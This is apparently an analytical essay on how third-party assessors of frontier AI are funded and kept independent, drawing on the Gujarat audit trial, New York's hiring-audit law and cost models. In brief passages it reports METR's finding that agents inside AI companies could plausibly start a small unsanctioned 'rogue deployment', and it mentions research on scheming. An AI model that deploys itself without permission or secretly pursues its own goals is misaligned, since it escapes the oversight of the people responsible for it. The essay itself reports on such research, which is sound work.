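An assessor can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum (which now has 12) rely on charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. Bak-Coleman also finds that people move between the members and the AI companies. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

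A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), lists gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses people who recently left a developer, used to consult for one or have a job offer from one. The standard requires assessors to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop assessors from worrying that they won't be invited back after a critical report.

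These ties give assessors reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that anyone has softened a report, so they don't support Bak-Coleman's claim that the resulting evaluations are "clearly captured". The story Bak-Coleman uses to illustrate the danger is invented. The point about future access is still hard to rebut, because it applies to every assessor who needs unreleased models, however the assessor is funded.

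Some organisations need that access less. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a comment on behalf of Redwood Research says that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Redwood can do much of its research without those relationships, but an assessor whose main business is testing models before release needs them to do its work.

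After the heads of several frontier companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for further conditions in an open letter on 18 September 2026, which has more than 100 signatories. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar frontier companies from owning or governing the evaluators or having other significant business with them. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

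These conditions allow a developer to pay for the evaluation. The rule on payment covers the current fee but not the evaluator's hope of another contract. The rule on other business is stricter, and might stop a firm like Schellman from both certifying Anthropic's management system and placing evaluators there. The letter's best safeguard may be its request that companies admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree, because a lenient report is easier to spot beside stricter ones.

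Stricter rules on staff would make recruitment harder. Most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to a Fortune (2026) article in favour of independent verification. If assessors could never hire former employees of developers, a field that is already short of staff would lose some of its best candidates. A waiting period, or a rule that nobody assesses a company while holding its shares, would do less damage. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares until some time later, so a firm may have to assign them to other clients at first.

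### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

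The old system had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who cheated. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements and made up the numbers.

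The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
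- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered repeat checks at plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
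| Particulate readings that repeat checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat checks put the share at 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the new system's rules rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

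The plants' emissions also fell by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that promotes trials of this kind. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of plants within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest audits therefore led plants to pollute less mainly where they expected the regulator to act on the results.

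The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence of the bonus's effect. The researchers also explain why the changes depend on each other. If the plant can still choose its auditor, a lenient firm keeps its advantage even when the money comes from a pool. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip the measurements. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee without doing more work.

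Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's new guidelines require random assignment and repeat checks. Plants now pay a fixed price, and software picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City created a market for AI audits by law. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

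*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on the first months, when 155 students checked 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Employers can easily avoid the audit requirement because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two supermarkets could use the same ranking program, and the one that told its recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among several would need no audit. An outsider can't see how much weight the ranking carries, so a missing audit report doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Some of the other 373 employers may have broken the law, while others may have used no such tool or sent their notices by email.

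Employers also have reasons to withhold a bad audit result. The theoretical maximum fine for breaking the law is $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows bias could help applicants or federal officials bring a far more expensive discrimination case. The city keeps no central register of audits, and the authors knew of no complaints when the study came out.

Nearly all the published audits showed selection ratios above 0.8. A ratio below that is conventionally a warning sign in American discrimination cases. In the paired test of the recruitment program, 24% of the women's applications and 30% of the men's reached the shortlist, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.8, just high enough to avoid the warning. But New York would let the supermarket use the program even if the ratio were 0.5, because the law requires an audit but not a good result. The high published ratios could mean that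 the tools were fair, that the auditors were lenient, or that employers withheld the bad reports. Because the study can't distinguish between these explanations, it is weaker evidence about auditors' honesty than the Gujarat trial.

New York State's Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called it "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144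 statistics*. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless". It also reports that the bill originally covered most hiring tools, but the city changed its scope late in the drafting. The Center for Democracy and Technology also thinks the scope is too narrow to change what employers do. A legal duty can therefore create little demand for audits, let alone good ones, if the people who have to pay for them also decide whether the duty applies to them.

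### How far this applies to frontier developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors, but believe all markets for outside audits share the basic conflict of interest. The incentive they studied is present in frontier AI, though the remedy would be harder to copy there.

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so random assignment usually paired strangers. The White House accord has only six signatories, and only a few assessors can test for any one danger, so a developer would soon be paired with the same assessor again. Having few developers also helps, because a regulator can list the companies that need an audit, and fewer could then excuse themselves as New York's employers did. But a regulator may not know about a model that a developer uses only internally, so a missing audit would again prove nothing in that case.

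Governments may have less power over frontier developers than the regulator in the trial had over the plants. The plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million invested, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. A frontier developer can hire better lawyers than its assessor, and the government may depend on the company for economic growth or defence. If officials are unlikely to act on a bad report, developers have less reason to fix the problems it describes.

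**Technical knowledge.** The engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements with the same methods and equipment. If two frontier assessors disagree about a model, however, one of them may be more skilled. A second assessor could still rerun the first one's tests from its logs, which would catch invented or selectively reported results but not a test that was too easy. The developer's own staff may also know of faults that no outsider would think to look for.

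Underpayment is less of a problem in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, because frontier developers can easily afford a proper fee. The trial is strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. But part of the improvement probably came from paying auditors enough to take measurements at all, so the trial is a poor guide to how much a similar reform would improve frontier assessment.

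### What the remedies change

| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The developer no longer pays its assessor directly | Access, and sometimes the choice of assessor |
| Neutral assignment | The developer can't shop for a lenient assessor | Access and day-to-day cooperation |
| Rotation | The relationship ends after a fixed period | Access, the fee and the choice of the next assessor |
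| Public grants | Part of the assessor's income comes from the state | Access, and fees once the grant ends |
| Liability | A negligent report can cost the assessor money | Access, the fee and the choice of assessor |

None of these takes away the developer's control over access. That would require a legal duty to admit the assessor, or a buyer who insists on it.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, several times Britain's one-off £11 million fund.

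The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and supply the initial funding, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, assessors would need good security and a record of testing models adversarially. They could report attempts at interference through a protected channel, and the scheme would penalise companies that retaliated. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deborah Raji, a researcher who has also worked as an auditor, named the lack of protection from retaliation as one of the obstacles AI auditors face.

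The fund's main weakness is that companies would contribute voluntarily. A company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop paying, and if it were one of five equal contributors, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Knowing this, the fund's managers might avoid assessors that contributors disliked. A competitor could also refuse to join and still benefit from the public trust that the scheme created. A compulsory levy would solve both problems but would require a law.

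Capital spending is also a poor basis for deciding who should pay. A company that builds its own data centres spends far more capital than one that rents the same chips, though their models may be equally dangerous. A levy on the computing power used to train and run general-purpose models, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. Someone would have to check the companies' figures, which would be easier if auditors already tracked chip use.

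Developers cannot easily found an institution that is independent of them. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the fund's first money and first members, and would probably influence its early rules on who counts as a qualified assessor. A government or a group of insurers could instead appoint the first board, with the companies providing only the money.

### The clearinghouse and neutral assignment

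In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a US federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, help fund new ones and assign them to audits. Developers would opt in and pay fees.

For example, the developer of a new model that might help with biological attacks would tell the clearinghouse that it needed an audit. The clearinghouse could list the accredited assessors with biologists on their staff, remove any with recent ties to the developer, and choose one of the rest at random. The clearinghouse would pay the assessor, who would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of being chosen again.

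The proposal for a clearinghouse that assigns assessors at random comes closer to the Gujarat reform than any other prominent American proposal. A bill that only licenses assessors can still let the developer choose its assessor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes one such bill, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, under which CAISI would license independent verification organisations, a model Fathom has spent two years developing. One advantage of the draft over random assignment is that it gives assessors someone to report to. If a developer broke the rules or its system posed an imminent threat, the organisation would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could go to court. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator, so a clearinghouse would need a similar link to someone with power to act.

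The most serious objection is that developers opt in, so one that expects a bad report can stay out, much as New York's employers could decide that their tools were exempt. Joining has to bring a benefit, such as eligibility for government contracts or cheaper insurance, or the clearinghouse will mostly examine the developers that need it least.

Political influence is another problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want private auditors under federal oversight instead of an agency that does the testing itself. But an administration could still use the clearinghouse to help one developer or punish another by influencing the choice of auditor. Random assignment under published rules would limit this, since officials could not choose the auditor once the list of eligible assessors was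 final.

Developers would also object to giving an unreleased model to an assessor they don't know. But if they could reject assessors on security grounds, they could use that power to avoid strict ones. The clearinghouse could instead check assessors' security before accrediting them, and allow a developer one refusal per audit, with published reasons.

Assignments would probably have to be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a whole frontier AI company certainly would. The assessor may grow closer to the client over that time, which makes repeat checks more important. Auditors in Gujarat who had recently undergone a repeat check reported more accurately even at plants under the old system, though the evidence for this is tentative. A clearinghouse might therefore improve many audits by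 repeating a few of them.

### Rotation and public grants

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the trial, but its audits were still corrupt. A plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. Rotation helps against friendships that develop over years, but only if someone other than the client picks the successor. It is also a burden in a small field, because a new team may need months to learn what the old one knew about a developer's systems.

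Public grants can pay an assessor's salaries between contracts, making it easier to turn down a client. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reported concerns that companies could capture the auditors they hire, and favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming. The European think tank interface also wants the EU to use grants and competitions to create a market for outside assessment.

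A start-up grant only postpones the conflict of interest. When the money runs out, the firm has to sell its services to developers, and it has more staff to pay than before. The sceptics' objection therefore applies to Britain's plan for the assurance market, which funds new methods but leaves clients to choose and pay their assessors. The government could partly answer the objection by requiring firms that take public money for frontier work to accept assignments from a neutral body, sell no consulting to the developers they assess, and publish their findings even when a developer objects.

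### Liability for negligent assessments

If assessors had to compensate people harmed by their careless reports, leniency would cost them more. NTIA thinks that good outside evaluation may require holding some evaluators liable, perhaps auditors, and protecting others from liability, perhaps researchers. Without such protection, the law may make assessors more lenient, because a developer hurt by a harsh report knows whom to sue, while people harmed by a lenient one may never learn that it existed.

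Liability would work better for everyday assurance than for frontier assessment. An applicant who missed out on a job because of the recruitment program could show that a competent auditor would have tested it for bias and that this auditor did not. Frontier assessment has no agreed standard of competence for judging the auditor. A disaster could also cause billions of dollars in damage, while a specialist firm with 20 employees would be bankrupt after paying a few million. Beyond that point, a larger penalty would give the firm no more reason to be careful.

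Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage, and an insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the assessor's work. But insurers have little experience pricing such policies, and an assessor that can't buy one will have to leave the market. Koivula and Tlaie instead emphasize the developers' own liability, which would give those with the most money and knowledge a reason to want an accurate report.

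A regulator can punish careless work without waiting for a disaster. If a repeat check shows that an assessor missed something obvious or invented a result, the regulator can withhold part of the fee and, for serious failures, withdraw the firm's accreditation. Gujarat's accuracy bonus, worth up to 17,500 rupees an audit, was a mild version of this, and auditors seem to have responded to it at once.

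## Who would pay for frontier assessment

Withdrawing a careless assessor's accreditation is a credible threat only if another firm can take over the work, and frontier assessment may have too few customers to support several firms. A frontier assessor has to hire scarce specialists, pay for computing power and secure its premises before it can test anything. A firm that certifies management systems, by contrast, needs little more than trained auditors and an accreditation, and has thousands of potential clients.

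### What a frontier team has to charge

As an illustration, suppose a team that assesses frontier models costs £7 million a year, and six developers each have four major releases a year, making 24 possible assessments. The £7 million is assumed to be fixed, because the team pays its staff and keeps its computers whether or not it is busy. It would break even by charging about £290,000 per assessment if it won all 24, but would have to charge £875,000 if it split them equally with two rivals and did only eight.

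Competition triples the price in this example because each rival needs its own specialists and secure premises, but the buyer also gets more work on each assessment. Fortune reported that AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier auditing, planned on $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, and $1.33 to the pound, £7 million employs about 20 people. Each assessment would get ten person-months of work with a single firm and 30 with three rivals.

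Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, or about £225,000 to £450,000. At those prices, the market could support one firm but not three. Even at the top of the range, 24 audits a year would bring in £10.8 million, enough to fund one and a half teams.

Brundage and colleagues report that a few large organisations dominate established product testing, partly because they can use the same laboratories, equipment and accreditation procedures for many kinds of product. Start-ups still enter every year to test for new or specialised dangers. A frontier assessor has few models to spread its costs over, so it would also have to use its staff and equipment for related work, such as testing the security of banks' AI agents.

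An assessor might cost less if it reviewed evidence instead of producing it. Buck, a Redwood Research author, distinguishes these two tasks and suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders will need to produce only a small part of the relevant facts, while the company reports the rest. A review team needs no cyber range and much less computing power. If it cost £2 million a year, it could break even on eight reviews at £250,000 each. The saving depends on the developer reporting honestly, so somebody would still have to test some of its claims.

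### How a duty or a contract changes the price

| Arrangement, with three firms that each cost £7 million a year | Assessments per firm | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers buy an assessment for every major release | 8 | £875,000 |
| They skip half of their releases | 4 | £1.75 million |
| A law requires one audit a year from each of the six | 2 | £3.5 million |
| A law covers every major release by 12 developers | 16 | £437,500 |
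| A government contract pays half of each firm's costs | 8 | £437,500 |

A legal duty to undergo assessment protects assessors from losing work when developers would rather skip it, but the wording of the duty affects how much work they get. A yearly audit, like the one Illinois requires, produces few contracts, so each has to be large. That could suit an audit of a whole company, which takes much longer than a test of one model. Requiring an assessment for each release would produce more work but miss models that a developer uses only internally.

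Under a retainer, a developer pays a fixed annual sum for continuous service. Two developers paying £1.75 million each would cover half of one evaluation firm's costs even in a year without releases. But each would supply a quarter of the firm's income, well above the 10% to 15% that financial auditors treat as a warning sign.

A government contract for the same amount would leave each firm less dependent on the companies it assesses. This would cost £3.5 million a year per firm, or £10.5 million a year for all three. Britain is paying NPL's Centre for AI Measurement £10.5 million over four years.

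A one-off grant of £10.5 million would fund one team with no other income for 18 months. If the team also sold eight assessments a year at £400,000 each, the grant would last about two years and nine months. After that, the team would have to double its price, find more customers or close.

### The same sum for a certifier

In another illustrative example, a firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates has fixed costs of £300,000 a year for accreditation, management and insurance. It charges each client £10,000 a year and spends £6,000 of that on auditors' time and travel. The remaining £4,000 goes towards the fixed costs, so the firm breaks even with 75 clients. Losing one client costs it £4,000 a year, while a frontier team that loses one of its eight assessments loses £875,000 and saves almost nothing.

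The certifier could in principle use its profits to support a frontier team between contracts. It would need another 1,750 clients to cover the team's full £7 million, or another 875 to cover half. A large international certifier might manage that, but a start-up would not. The owners would also have to spend all the profit from those clients on a team that might never earn it back. Public money for everyday assurance is therefore an expensive way to pay for frontier staff, even if the certifier is willing to employ them.

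### METR's donors and costs

METR, the non-profit that tests AI agents, is the closest real equivalent to the team in the example. Impala Digital's charity profile, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, puts METR's annual operating budget at about $8.2 million (£6.2 million), as reported in 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for much more, saying each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A team that cost £11 million a year and did eight assessments a year would have to charge about £1.4 million for each.

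In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, nearly nine times its 2025 budget. They may pay it over several years, but the total is still almost five times Britain's £11 million fund.

METR accepts no money from AI companies. Its funders include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences. It also earns a little from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. AISI is also a donor, so British public money already supports a private American frontier assessor.

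METR has tightened its rules on donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated fundraising post, Barnes was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It still uses large amounts of free model access from developers, which would be expensive to replace.

Donors have paid for work that no single developer had an obvious reason to buy. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes one example, a risk assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The donations also paid for new staff and an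 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

### Pay and security

Salaries are probably the largest cost. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of a METR job advertisement, gives a range of $285,548 to $503,116. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies, but researchers at those companies can also receive shares, which a non-profit cannot offer. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay has risen so fast.

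Security adds to the fixed costs. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small assessor that holds developers' secrets needs defences against the same kind of attack, even if it does only one assessment a year.

Some developers now want assessors to stay, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Six people at the salaries in METR's advertisement cost $1.7 million to $3 million a year. Because METR takes no money from AI companies,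 its donors are in effect paying for a service to Anthropic, which could easily afford it. Teams of that size at all six companies in the White House accord would need 36 people, which is more than all the technical and operations staff METR names on its website.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture is a general consultancy with many other clients to help cover its costs, so its work for Anthropic will be an early test of whether a general firm can do frontier assessment well.

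### Apollo's commercial route

Apollo Research made the opposite choice from METR. It started with philanthropic money, including a grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It had seen growing market demand for its evaluations and research, and expected to struggle to meet it as a non-profit.

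The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round. Juniper Ventures, the source of the $276 billion market forecast, also invested. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and governance work. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put that mission first.

Apollo's new product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. It could have thousands of customers, unlike an assessment of an unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the product and research teams learn from each other, so ordinary customers may improve Apollo's frontier work as well as help pay for it.

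The risk is that investors will want Apollo to concentrate on whatever sells best. In its May update, Apollo called evaluations a "second priority" in its research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Its reason was scientific: tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo still considers evaluation campaigns central. Even so, a public funder would need to specify how much assessment it was buying.

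### How far philanthropy can go

Koivula and Tlaie argued in 2025 that philanthropic support was too unpredictable and too small for a lasting industry. METR's $71 million weakens the objection about size, at least for the best-known assessor. But the field depends heavily on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in October 2026 alone. Epoch measures AI progress and is not mainly an assessor, but Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI and gave Apollo its initial funding. If it changed its priorities, several organisations would lose money at once.

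AVERI takes no money from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It also accepts donations from those companies' non-executive employees, which METR would refuse.

Donors' money can also make an assessor less acceptable to politicians. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. A wider group of donors would help but would not remove the suspicion that staff share their funders' views.

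### Insurers, investors and customers

Insurers have paid for inspection before. According to Koivula and Tlaie, a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection organisations. Inspection was worth paying for because a boiler's owner stood to lose the boiler and probably the building.

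Brundage told Fortune that insurers might similarly require an audit before covering AI developers or companies that depend on AI. The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, has donated to AVERI. But an insurer has little reason to investigate losses above its policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage, and an assessment would halve that chance. The assessment would be worth £5 million a year to the public. An insurer whose policy pays at most £50 million would save an average of £25,000 a year, far too little to pay for an £875,000 assessment.

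An insurer would have more at stake if hundreds of its clients relied on the same model, because one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. Insurers usually limit or exclude cover for such linked losses. They could help pay for tests of common failures, such as agents deleting a client's files, but catastrophic risk is much harder for them to price.

Investors can lose more than insurers, and Brundage expects some to demand audits before they put billions into a developer. A publicly listed developer could also face lawsuits if it failed to assess a risk that later reduced its share price. Yet an investor with £1 billion in a company can lose only £1 billion, even if the company causes £100 billion of damage. Investors who learn of a danger may also prefer to keep the audit report private until they have sold their shares.

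Large customers mostly want to know whether a product will work for them. A bank might pay to find out whether an AI agent leaks its account data, but it has little reason to pay for research into whether strangers could use the same model to make a weapon. Customers also wait for each other to act. If 1,000 companies use a model, they could split an £875,000 assessment for £875 each, but none wants to organise the purchase while others benefit for free. Partnership on AI and Resaro add that smaller companies usually can't afford thorough tests designed for their own use.

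Rival developers have the staff and money to examine each other's models. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies do this. A rival would look hard for faults, but it could also copy what it learned or exaggerate the danger to win customers.

Only governments and philanthropists therefore have a reason to pay for investigating harm to the public beyond what a developer, insurer or investor could lose. Liability law can make developers care about more of the damage, but no company can pay out more than it and its insurers have. Of the two, only governments can also compel developers to pay for assessment, including through the levies discussed earlier.

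### What a funder could buy for £10.5 million

A funder that wants to build capacity for frontier assessment could spend the money in at least four ways. The table uses the costs from the example and assumes that a training post costs £150,000 a year, including supervision.

| Method | What £10.5 million buys |
|---|---|
| Ring-fenced grant | All of one team's costs for 18 months |
| Advance purchase commitment | Twelve assessments at £875,000 each |
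| Standing contract | Half of one team's costs for three years |
| Training posts | Seventy people for a year |

**Ring-fenced grants** can be spent only on frontier assessment. They suit a country with no capable firm, because a new team needs money for staff and secure premises before it has anything to sell. The team could waste the money by presenting ordinary work, such as testing a chatbot with well-known jailbreaks, as frontier assessment. It could also do good work for 18 months and then close for lack of customers. The funder can limit its losses by holding back half the grant until a developer has given the team access to an unreleased model. If the funder supports a charity with generous donors, it should also check that the grant adds staff rather than just replacing donations.

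With an *advance purchase commitment*, a government promises to buy a set number of assessments at an agreed price from any firm that proves its competence. It pays only on delivery, so it loses little if nobody qualifies. A firm could use the promise to raise money from investors. The government should specify the question, such as whether a model can break into a defended network, and let assessors update the methods. If it fixed the methods years ahead, it could waste money on obsolete tests.

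The promise also has to be believable. Britain abolished the department responsible for its assurance programme within a year of publishing the roadmap, so investors would want a contract that binds the next minister. A developer or the US government could still prevent an assessment by refusing access to a model. A small firm could not absorb that loss, so the contract should specify who bears it.

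A **standing contract** pays a firm to keep a team ready and do an agreed amount of work each year. It provides continuity that per-release fees do not. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. A team on a standing contract could examine models during development and investigate an accident at short notice.

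A standing contract could waste money on specialists who sit idle or stop improving. To guard against this, a government could require a minimum number of assessments, have AISI repeat some of them, and give the team other work between releases, such as building tests that other assessors can use. Two smaller contracts that end in different years would cost more to manage but leave the government with a working assessor if one firm failed. For £10.5 million, a standing contract probably gives better value than a grant once a competent firm exists. The firm has to earn the other half of its income elsewhere, and the government has three years to create a legal duty that brings in customers.

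Training posts address the shortage of people directly. Seventy trainees would be a large addition to a field that had a few hundred full-time staff in January 2026. A trainee could spend six months testing models at AISI and six at a private assessor. An experienced auditor or security tester would need less time than a new graduate. But 70 trainees would overwhelm organisations with 20 or 30 staff, so a funder would have to spread them over several years.

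Many trainees might then leave for AI companies. If half did, training would have cost £300,000 for each person who stayed in assessment. Requiring trainees to work for an assessor for two years, or repay part of the cost, would keep some of them longer. Those who left could still be useful in developers' own safety teams, which also need people who know how to test models, but taxpayers would have paid to train staff for some of the richest companies in the world.
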